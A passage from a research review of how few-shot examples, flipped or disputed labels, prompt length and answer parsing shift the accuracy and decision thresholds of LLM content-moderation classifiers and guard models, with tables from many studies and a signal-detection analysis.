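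When the pairing changed partway through the prompt, the models favoured the later version, even when they had seen equal numbers of examples of each. This differs from ordinary recency bias because the models carry over a rule rather than a label. Suppose a platform used to remove posts that mention drug doses and now allows them. If a prompt contained both old and new decisions, the model would probably follow whichever came last.

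All these models are obsolete, but a more recent study points the same way. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are some of the accuracies for the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
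| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| Same question? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On hate speech, adding correctly labeled examples improved performance by 0.4 points, while adding examples with flipped labels reduced it by almost 13. A developer who adds examples for this task therefore risks a large loss from bad labels for a small potential gain.

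The paper's main result is that the models' "semantic override rate" was zero, which Krishna Kumar takes as proof that examples can't redefine a label. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are more informative. On film reviews, the model's answers matched the flipped labels about half the time, so the labels do affect a model of this size.

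A single edit can make every label in a prompt wrong. If a developer changes the question from "Does this violate the policy?" to "Is this safe?" and leaves the examples unchanged, every "Yes" and "No" is reversed. Scattered errors are more common. The researchers disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels, and none of these studies reports how that rate of error affects a safety prompt.

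### Where the wrong answer enters

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined when false examples take effect inside a language model. A model processes text in a series of layers, each revising the result of the one before. Using a technique known as the logit lens, they applied the model's final output step to each earlier layer's result, which gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

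One study tested 11 models on 14 datasets, including the ETHOS hate speech data and three sets of tweets about hate speech or abuse-prone topics, with up to 40 examples per prompt. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones, as the later layers replaced answers that had been better midway. In GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

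The researchers then switched off the later layers altogether:

| Model | Wrong examples: whole model | Wrong examples: later layers off | Correct examples: whole model | Correct examples: later layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J recovered 10 points, but the other two models recovered less than three. Even in GPT-J, the early layers did not reach the accuracy achieved with correct examples. These results don't show that the model "knew" the right answer and then dropped it.

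With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower when all the labels were wrong than when they were correct, and 12 points lower when half were wrong. The study set the cut-off for two-class tasks at the median of the model's scores, so a uniform bias towards one label can't explain these drops.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the damage to attention heads that attend to the labels of examples from the same class as the new item. Given the word "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". If the prompt has labelled those vegetables "sport", the head raises the probability of "sport". The five strongest heads in GPT-J added 6.5 more to the raw score of the false label than to that of the true one, while five random heads added almost nothing.

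Removing those five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between wrong and correct examples across the 14 datasets. This is good evidence that copying labels causes some of the harm. The evidence is weaker for safety judgments, because on ETHOS removing the heads widened the gap by about 5% when half the labels were wrong.

### When an example resembles the item

Copying a correct label can also do harm when the new item looks like the example but deserves the opposite verdict. For example, a slur aimed at someone and the same slur quoted by its target share most of their words, and so do a threat and a report of that threat to the police.

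A simple way to picture this is to add a third term to the log-odds:

log-odds = evidence + bias + *c* × Σ (similarity of example *i* × *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is +1 if example *i* is a violation and −1 if it is harmless, and *c* is the strength of the copying. This is an illustration, and none of the studies fitted such a formula. Suppose the new comment is "He told my kids that people like us are vermin". It carries evidence of −1.0, the bias is zero and *c* is 2. The prompt has two examples:

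| Example labelled "Yes" | Example labelled "No" | Copying term | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People like you are vermin" (similarity 0.9) | A comment about football (0.1) | 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = +1.6 | +0.6: flag |
| "People like you are vermin" (similarity 0.9) | Another victim quoting the insult (0.9) | 2 × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0 | −1.0: no flag |

Both prompts have one example of each class, so counting labels would not reveal the problem. It depends on whether the harmless examples are as similar to the item being judged as the harmful ones are.

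This could explain why similar examples caused more false alarms than prototypes on Bluesky. With nine harm labels to one safe label, closer matches would push the sum further towards harm.

Direct evidence on near-identical texts is scarce. The heads that Halawi and colleagues identified respond to examples of the same class, which need not share most of their words. Min and colleagues tried the most extreme case, in which every example was the test item itself with a random label. This prompt did significantly worse than most other prompts with examples. They attribute this to the repetition, which may make the text look like a divider between examples. Since the labels were random, the result doesn't show whether the model copied them.

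### Three ways to choose examples on HateCheck

HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English sentences, suits this question because many of its harmless sentences were written to resemble hateful ones. It includes sentences made from templates such as "I hate [group]" and "Let me be clear: I don't hate [group]", filled in with the names of different groups. Bateni's (2026) bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, used it to test three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

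The few-shot prompts had four hateful and four harmless examples in alternation. Bateni chose them in three ways:

- at random;
- for diversity, by grouping the sentences of each class into four clusters by meaning and taking the most central one from each;
- by similarity, taking the four nearest sentences from each class for every new item.

Each prompt had no definition of hate speech, the definition by HateCheck's authors, or a structured one that spelled out the protected groups, the kinds of insult and the possible consequences. The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes:

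| Examples | Gemma 2: no definition / authors' / structured | Llama 3.2: no definition / authors' / structured | Qwen2.5: no definition / authors' / structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 / 82.5 / 82.0 | 80.2 / 80.0 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 83.1 / 80.9 |
| Random | 77.8 / 78.5 / 77.6 | 84.0 / 82.9 / 82.1 | 83.8 / 82.8 / 83.2 |
| Diverse | 80.9 / 80.0 / 78.7 | 83.9 / 82.0 / 80.9 | 84.0 / 83.5 / 83.4 |
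| Nearest | 87.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 94.3 / 93.3 / 93.8 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 90.7 |

Few-shot prompting scored above zero-shot on average, by about one point with random or diverse examples and nine with the nearest ones. Gemma 2 was an exception. Random or diverse examples lowered its score by 2.5 to 4.5 points when the prompt contained a definition, but raised it by 3 to 6 points when it didn't. This fits the idea that rules and examples supply much of the same information, though here adding examples to a definition lowered the score instead of just raising it less. Bateni suggests that the smallest model handles long prompts worst.

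The gains from using the nearest examples would probably be smaller elsewhere. Bateni drew the examples from the test set, leaving out only the item being judged. For "I hate women", the closest hateful sentence is "I despise women" and the closest harmless one is "Let me be clear: I don't hate women". With such examples, a model can do well by copying the label of the sentence with the same structure. Such clear pairs are rare in a live stream of posts, except where people post the same text repeatedly.

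Still, the result is a useful contrast to the one from Bluesky. The best combination of model and prompt, Llama 3.2 with the nearest examples and no definition, flagged 7.9% of the harmless sentences, compared with an average of 32.4% across all 36 combinations. Its prompt always included equal numbers of the nearest hateful and harmless examples, so similar hateful examples never appeared without harmless ones. The thesis didn't test retrieval without this balance, so it can't show how much the balance contributed.

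Averaged over all combinations, the models correctly passed only 38.5% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and 64.2% of those that use a reclaimed slur. The thesis doesn't break these figures down by type of example, though that breakdown would have been the most direct test of copying.

### Examples that annotators dispute

So far, each label has counted as either right or wrong, but many moderation labels come from close votes. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe a dataset of tweets in which five people judged whether each one was offensive. They were unanimous on 43% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%, where one changed vote would reverse the label.

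Such splits can reflect annotators' backgrounds rather than carelessness. In a dataset of tweets about Brexit, some annotators were Muslim immigrants or students and the others were Western researchers. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed about a tweet, only the first group judged it hateful. Using one of these tweets as an example steers the model toward one group's judgment, and the label doesn't show whether that is the right judgment to adopt.

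Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco tested whether disputed texts make better or worse examples. They used six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and five English datasets covering sexism, hate speech and offensive language. They used a statistical tool to estimate how uncertain each label was, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The "difficult" examples were the ten most uncertain texts in each class, and the "ambiguous" ones had uncertainty close to the median for their class. A third set was chosen at random. They tested each set in two orders, one with all the harmless examples first and one mixed.

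The name "ambiguous" is misleading because the annotators probably nearly agreed on many of these examples, given that the median uncertainty over all texts was below 0.08 on four of the five datasets.

On average, few-shot prompting scored well above zero-shot, with a mean F1 over the two classes of 66.7 to 68.3, compared with 57.2 without examples. Qwen2.5 72B often gave no readable answer without examples, and the study scored those responses as "harmless", but the average gain is still 8 to 9 points when that model is excluded. The zero-shot prompt did not define the kind of content to look for, so examples could add a lot of information.

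How the researchers chose the examples made little difference to the average score. Averaged over the two orders, the score was 67.4 for both disputed and random examples and 68.0 for examples near the median. The order had no consistent effect either, although it changed individual scores by up to 20 points.

The paper says that few-shot prompting beat zero-shot on every dataset, whatever the type and order of the examples. Its own results contradict this for Llama 3 70B, the model with the best zero-shot average. Each cell gives F1 with the harmless examples first, then in mixed order:

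| Dataset | No examples | Near the median | Most disputed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (EDOS) | 67.2 | 71.9 / 75.2 | 71.4 / 70.8 | 70.3 / 72.9 |
| Hate speech (Brexit) | 59.9 | 65.3 / 69.8 | 67.3 / 69.1 | 64.2 / 65.9 |
| Hate speech (Gab) | 66.6 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 63.7 / 60.7 | 67.0 / 67.0 |
| Offensive tweets | 74.7 | 76.1 / 71.7 | 71.6 / 71.9 | 70.0 / 69.2 |
| Offensive posts (SBIC) | 78.1 | 80.3 / 79.1 | 77.1 / 77.9 | 78.7 / 78.5 |

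Eleven of the 30 few-shot scores are below the zero-shot score for the same dataset. Six of them came from disputed examples, three from examples near the median and two from random ones. The worst drop, almost six points, came from disputed examples on posts from Gab, a social network with loose rules on speech. This suggests that disputed examples are riskier for a model that already does well without examples, but the evidence comes from one model and one set of examples of each type per dataset.

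## Longer prompts, unreadable answers and models that gain nothing from examples

Examples can also change how a model words its answer. If the program that reads the answers isn't written to handle the new wording, measured accuracy changes even if the model's judgments stay the same. The evidence comes from news classification and maths problems, but any guardrail that extracts a verdict from written text could have the same problem.

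### Answers that the program cannot read

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 AG News articles into four topics (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology), with zero to eight examples in the prompt. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the topics:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
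| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from a single example, while the other two Llama models did best without examples. The gains of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to be statistically significant on 200 articles.

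The scores for Llama 3.3 70B are corrected ones. The researchers' first program failed to read many of this model's replies, and it failed more often when the prompt contained examples:

| Examples | Topics they can cover | Replies unread at first | F1 at first | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
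| 3 | 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 4 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 4 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With the first program, five examples appeared to cut F1 by 54 points. After the correction, the drop was 12 points.

The paper's account of the error doesn't match its own code, though. The program it presents as faulty searches each reply for the category names, so it would have found "World" in the paper's own example of a failed reply. That reply is also longer than the study's limit of 20 tokens. The only replies that the corrected program can read and this one can't are variant spellings of "Science/Technology". If those had made up three quarters of the replies, the corrected F1 could not have reached 0.785, because only a quarter of the articles belong to that topic. The failures probably came from a different version of the program.

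Even the corrected scores may include misread answers. The new program takes the first category name it finds, so it would read "The world's largest chip maker, so Business" as "World". Dwivedi and Soni suspect that examples made the model write longer replies, with other text around the label. If they are right, such misreadings are likely, and a failure rate of zero wouldn't rule them out.

Missing labels may explain another part of the drop. Two examples can show only two of the four topics, and the score partly recovered once the examples could cover all four. But the instructions listed every topic, and the model must have used at least one of the missing labels, because a classifier that never uses two of four labels has an average F1 of at most 0.5. One example leaves out three topics, yet it lowered the score less than two did. With eight examples, two per topic, F1 was still 13 points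 below the zero-shot score. The study averages its scores for each topic over all the prompts, so we can't tell whether scores fell most on the missing topics.

Dwivedi and Soni think the single example taught Llama 3.1 8B the answer format. This is plausible, though they give no failure rates for this model. They attribute the model's collapse at eight examples to the length of the prompt. That is harder to believe, because eight short news items take up a tiny part of the text it can process at once.

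Errors in reading answers can also make examples look more helpful than they are. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models school maths problems along with worked solutions to other problems. Their simplest scoring program looked for the marker that precedes the final answer in the dataset's solutions. With one example, Qwen2.5 7B rarely used this marker, so the program couldn't read 96.5% of its answers and put its accuracy at 3.0%. With 16 examples, the model had learned to use the marker, and its measured accuracy rose to 81.1%. The researchers then asked the model to restate only the final number from each solution. By this measure, the accuracy of the same solutions fell slightly, from 86.9% with one example to 84.5% with 16.

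Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar error in widely used scoring programs for the same problems. The programs took the last number in the reply as the answer, but models given no examples put their answer inside a box command, as instructed. Few-shot prompts appeared to do better at first, but zero-shot prompts scored highest once the researchers fixed the error.

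The developer of a guardrail also has to decide what happens to a post when the model's verdict is unreadable. Suppose 25 of 1,000 posts are harmful and 5% of the replies are unreadable, spread evenly across harmful and harmless posts. Treating unreadable replies as "safe" lets through about one more harmful post, while treating them as violations adds up to 49 false alarms. Either choice could look like a change in the model's judgment. Developers can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of the label words, or by using software that allows the model to output only a valid label.

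### Length without content

Examples make a prompt several times longer, and the extra length might make answers worse whatever the examples contain. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from that of content in 12 open models. The models had to sort 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics and predict the outcomes of 196 Ukrainian court cases. Two gave unusable answers, which left ten to compare.

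The study compares a model's internal state, the list of numbers it has computed at the point where it is about to answer, under three prompts: one without examples, one with examples, and one with random text of the same length in place of the examples. The distance between two states is

shift = 1 − cos(state without examples, state with added text)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a shift of zero means that the added text left the direction unchanged. Ovcharov then defines

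content delta = shift from real examples − shift from random text

This is meant to be the part of the shift that comes from what the examples contain. Here are some of the results on news topics:

| Model | Accuracy without → with examples | Shift from examples | Shift from random text | Content delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 33.3% → 56.9% | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% → 54.4% | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 |
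| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% → 73.0% | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% → 72.5% | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% → 59.3% | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3% → 55.9% | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 |

The total shift in a model's internal state barely correlated with its change in accuracy (0.20). If examples do harm by disturbing that state, the models with the largest shifts should lose the most accuracy. Models with a higher content delta instead tended to gain more from examples (a rank correlation of 0.65). In Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that lost accuracy on news, random text alone produced 79% of the shift.

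Llama was an exception in this respect. According to the abstract, length accounts for 40% to 79% of the shift, but in the study's own figures this holds for only three of the 12 models. For the other nine, length accounts for a third or less.

The link between content delta and benefit is also weak evidence. It rests on ten models and is barely significant (p = 0.043), and the correlation falls to 0.50 without Granite. Zero-shot accuracy is a simpler measure and does at least as well, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 with the gain from examples in the same data. Models that started with low accuracy gained most, as in several of the moderation studies.

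To test whether the examples were causing harm, Ovcharov blocked Llama's attention from the final token, where the answer starts, to the examples. Accuracy rose from 55.9% (114 of 204 items) to 59.3% (121), slightly above the 58.3% (119) without examples. Ovcharov calls this causal proof that the examples harm the model, but a difference of seven items is weak evidence, and the five-item drop from adding examples wasn't statistically significant. The block was also incomplete, because the news text's tokens could still attend to the examples and pass information to the final token.

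Measuring accuracy with the random text in place of the examples would have tested the effect of prompt length more directly, but the study reports only the internal shifts for those prompts.

In both studies, examples didn't help Llama 3.3 70B sort news. The model lost 27 points of F1 with two examples on AG News, but 2.5 points of accuracy in Ukrainian. With about 200 texts in each test, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these losses. The tests differed in language, number of topics and starting accuracy, and Ovcharov used a compressed version of the model that stores each weight in four bits. The larger loss also comes from the study whose program for reading answers is doubtful. Together, the results are a fair reason to test this model without examples first, but they don't establish why examples fail to help it.

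Long prompts can also do harm by cutting off part of the item to be judged. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, asked models to grade the difficulty of texts and added up to three examples for each grade. For 25% of the articles in Newsela, a set of long news articles, at least one prompt cut off part of the text to be graded. The models' ranking of the Newsela articles became slightly worse with every added example, and the rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.75. On a set of short texts, it rose from 0.55 to 0.64. In content moderation, a cut could remove the only sentence that breaks the policy.

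### Longer prompts in safety tests

Safety studies of prompt length have padded prompts with ordinary text rather than labelled examples, and have mostly tested guard models. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the prompt made guard models more likely to answer "safe", so they raised fewer false alarms on harmless requests but missed more harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) placed a harmful passage at different points in harmless filler, and several guard models did much worse when the passage came early in a long text.

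The topic of the padding also matters. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 open guard models and found that they recognised harmful content more often when the surrounding text was on the same topic than when it was random. The difference was about 2 to 4 percentage points, and only gpt-oss-safeguard-20b showed the opposite pattern. The study suggests that text on a related topic keeps the model sensitive to risk.

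Prompt length is an unlikely cause of the extra flagging on Bluesky. Harmless padding made guard models flag less, whereas a hundred mostly harmful examples made general-purpose models flag more. Longer prompts might still make models follow a written policy less closely, because each example moves the policy further from the item and the verdict, but no study has measured this.

### Examples for models that already reason

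A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model of that name, one of the first open reasoning models, states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It recommends describing the problem without examples, but gives no figures to support the claim.

Tests on hard problems support the warning when the examples contain worked reasoning. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's detailed solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, though AIME 2025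 has only 30 problems.

The researchers found that models often treated the new problem as if it were the one in the example. In one case, both problems mentioned the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step that split the digits into two groups, which was useless for the new problem. This resembles copying labels from similar posts, except that the model copies reasoning. When Wang and colleagues let a model reason with the example in view but deleted it before the final answer, accuracy partly recovered.

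The style of the examples seems to matter as well. Pushkin and colleagues compared the dataset's own solutions with solutions that each model had written itself. The table shows accuracy on the school maths problems, with the best result for each kind of example:

| Model | Problem only | Plus "Let's think step by step" | Dataset's solutions as examples | Model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
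| Mathstral 7B (trained for maths) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Using the dataset's solutions as examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, but using solutions Mathstral had written itself did not cause a comparable drop. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating an unfamiliar style interferes with a model's existing ability to reason. The dataset's solutions raised Llama's score by 13 points, but a one-sentence instruction raised it just as much.

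Cheng and colleagues likewise found that examples helped weak or old models such as Llama 2 7B but rarely helped recent ones. When they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", the recent models' accuracy hardly changed, so these models apparently made little use of the examples. According to a November 2026 model report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, examples can restrict how long a model reasons about hard problems, so the model's developers test it on such problems without examples. A moderation example with a one-word verdict contains no reasoning, so it could plausibly have the same effect on a model that reasons in its visible reply.

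Examples can, however, help in classification, where they usually contain only a text and a label. Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to rate product reviews on a five-point scale. Its accuracy was 76.8% without examples, 81.1% with five and 91.3% with 30, which contradicts the claim in the model's own report that examples "consistently" degrade its performance. But accuracy fell to 82.6% with 50 examples, and the study tested only one set of examples of each size, so the peak may partly reflect a lucky set. Two smaller versions of the model lost between one and four percentage points with five examples.

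Examples do seem to help less when models reason first. In the readability study, the first example per grade improved the rank correlation by 0.080 when models answered directly but by only 0.016 when they reasoned first. Thieffry and Martinc found a much smaller difference between the two on measures of exact accuracy. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) gave GPT-5 four examples on five classification tasks, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. F1 rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. One of the tasks was AG News, on which examples had made Llama 3.3 70B much worse.

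Newer models can still learn a lot from examples when the prompt contains the information in no other form. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out the positions of fruit names in an invented network. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 examples. Examples might similarly help a model apply a moderation policy with unusual rules that nobody has written down.

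None of the experiments with worked reasoning involved a safety task. The closest is Mittal and colleagues' toxic-comment prompt, whose examples explained their verdicts. Those examples barely changed accuracy, and the model used predates reasoning models. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which studies hate speech detection with a 4-billion-parameter model, omits few-shot results because the researchers couldn't write a few-shot prompt that matched their zero-shot one. They don't say how many they tried.

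In the Bluesky study, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL was among the models that flagged far too many random posts when given label-only examples, so reasoning before the verdict didn't prevent this. But Majumdar and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the examples fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning reduced the over-flagging or increased it.

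## Whether examples move the threshold or weaken the judgment

When examples make a safety classifier worse, the fix depends on what they changed. If they only moved the threshold, the developer can move it back by choosing another cut-off for the log-odds. If they weakened discrimination, harmful and harmless items get more similar scores, and no cut-off separates them as well as before. Either problem can lower accuracy and F1, so a drop in these metrics doesn't show which one occurred.

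A new cut-off can correct a constant bias. It can also correct for a prompt that shrinks every score by the same factor, as irrelevant text roughly did in the picture-question model, because the items stay in the same order. Discrimination falls only when the prompt changes that order, so that some harmless items rank above harmful ones.

### Two numbers instead of one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain yes/no judgments, measures the two things separately. Both measures use the hit rate (another name for recall) and the false-alarm rate:

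d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination and is zero for a classifier that guesses. The second, c, is the criterion, or threshold. It is negative when the classifier tends to flag and positive when it tends not to.

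Suppose a classifier catches 84% of harmful items and flags 16% of harmless ones, so its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. If examples make it catch 93% of harmful items and flag 31% of harmless ones, d′ is still 2 and c is −0.5, so only the threshold has moved. If examples instead make it flag 31% of harmless items while it still catches only 84% of harmful ones, d′ drops to 1.5.

The formulas assume that the scores of harmful items and of harmless items form bell curves of equal width, with one cut-off for all items. If the widths differ, moving the cut-off also changes d′ a little. A rate of 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so researchers often add half an item to the count and one to the total.

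A study that records scores as well as verdicts can avoid the cut-off. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) converts AUROC to d′ by multiplying z(AUROC) by √2.

A setting that appears to change only the threshold may also affect discrimination. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, over 168,000 trials with three models. Raising the temperature changed the threshold and improved discrimination.

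### Threshold shifts in the published counts

The video judge and Bluesky studies don't report d′ or c, so the values in the next two tables are calculated from the studies' error figures.

For the video judge, a hit is an answer that both the judge and the humans accepted. Humans accepted 113 of the 200 NExT-QA answers. With mostly "Yes" examples, the judge accepted 106 of those (94%) and 66 of the other 87 (76%), which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −1.12.

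| "Yes" : "No" in the examples | NExT-QA: d′ | NExT-QA: c | MSVD-QA: d′ | MSVD-QA: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.93 | −0.16 | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| 2 : 2 (first set) | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| 2 : 2 (second set) | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.84 | −1.12 | 0.71 | −0.91 |

On NExT-QA, going from mostly "No" to mostly "Yes" examples moved c by almost a full unit but changed d′ by only 0.1, and each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2. The jump in acceptance was therefore mainly a threshold shift. Ahmad and colleagues also cite the judge's low agreement with humans after the jump, a kappa of 0.2 where 1 is perfect. But kappa falls when the judge's threshold moves away from the humans' threshold, even if discrimination stays the same.

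A balanced set of examples gave the lowest d′ on both datasets. On NExT-QA, its d′ was 0.5 below that of the mostly-"No" set, about twice the standard error of the difference. So balancing the labels kept the threshold in place but did not guarantee good discrimination, which may depend more on which examples the prompt contains. The paper gives no matching counts for a prompt without examples, so it is unclear whether the judge did worse with this set than it would have with no examples.

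On Bluesky, the recalculation reverses the impression that F1 gives. Gemma 4's F1 on the random posts was lower with prototypes than with the full policy, but its d′ was higher:

| Model | Posts | d′: policy → prototypes | c: policy → prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Random | 2.4 → 3.0 | 0.79 → 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 | Random | 2.1 → 2.7 | 0.82 → 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Random | 2.6 → 2.6 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
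| Gemma 4 | Near misses | 2.2 → 2.8 | −0.08 → −0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 | Near misses | 2.0 → 2.2 | −0.08 → −0.55 |

Only about 24 of the random posts were harmful, so these d′ values are very uncertain. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% interval for Gemma 4's change is about −0.3 to +1.5 for d′ and −1.1 to −0.2 for c. Only the interval for c excludes zero, so the random posts show that the threshold moved, but not that discrimination improved.

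On the near misses, which include about 346 harmful posts, the interval for the gain in d′ is about 0.3 to 1.0 for Gemma 4 and −0.1 to +0.5 for GPT-5.6. Gemma 4's gain is unlikely to come from unequal spread in the scores, because the scores of harmless posts would have to vary several times as much as those of harmful ones. However, Gemma 4's verdicts with examples combined three calls per post, so they don't come from a single cut-off.

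If Gemma 4's d′ on random posts really was 3.0 with prototypes, a stricter cut-off could have lowered its false-alarm rate to the policy prompt's 2.3% and still caught about 85% of the harmful posts, compared with 67% for the policy prompt. But a developer can only move a cut-off if the system outputs a score. In their policy prompts, Majumdar and colleagues asked for a category and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, which leaves little room to adjust the cut-off.

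Google's older toxic-comment prompt is an even clearer case of examples moving the threshold rather than weakening the judgment. The same calculation gives a d′ of 1.74 without examples and 1.73 with them, while the criterion falls from 0.26 to 0.11.

### Other text that moves the threshold

Two studies from 2026 measured d′ and c directly, but the text they added to the prompt was not a set of labelled examples. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested models that check step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Before the request, the researchers inserted a finished exchange in which the same model had checked a different solution and then written a corrected one. They kept the request itself exactly the same, character for character. In a control condition, the inserted exchange was equally long, but the model only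 restated a problem.

The study used three open models and five wordings of the request. In all 15 combinations, the check-and-repair exchange lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points relative to the control. The researchers also ran 929 incorrect solutions to see whether the models missed more errors. Compared with having no earlier exchange, the check-and-repair exchange moved the threshold, c, towards flagging less in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these shifts were statistically significant, but none of the changes in d′, the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, were significant.

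In Ministral 3 14B, for example, the threshold moved but discrimination barely changed. The false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and the hit rate from 96.9% to 95.7%, so d′ stayed at about 1.4. A small change in discrimination could still have gone unnoticed, because d′ has twice the standard error of the threshold measure, c, in this design. Thirteen of the 15 estimates of the change in d′ were slightly positive.

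The more lenient threshold was probably an improvement here. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 of them plainly wrong. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in six. When the two Qwen models reasoned before answering, c still shifted and d′ still didn't, but balanced accuracy no longer improved.

However, an earlier check does not act like a labelled example. When Ministral had found an error in the earlier solution, its false alarms fell by a further 4 to 6 points. Majority-label bias would have raised them, since the prompt then contained the verdict "incorrect". The other two models showed no consistent difference. The researchers had also excluded two Gemma models that did not react to changes in framing, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after the exchange. We therefore can't assume that the shift goes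 in the same direction in other models, let alone with few-shot safety prompts.

The other study is closer to safety but measures refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The eight kinds of prompt set priorities such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, and each kind had vague and more explicit versions. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

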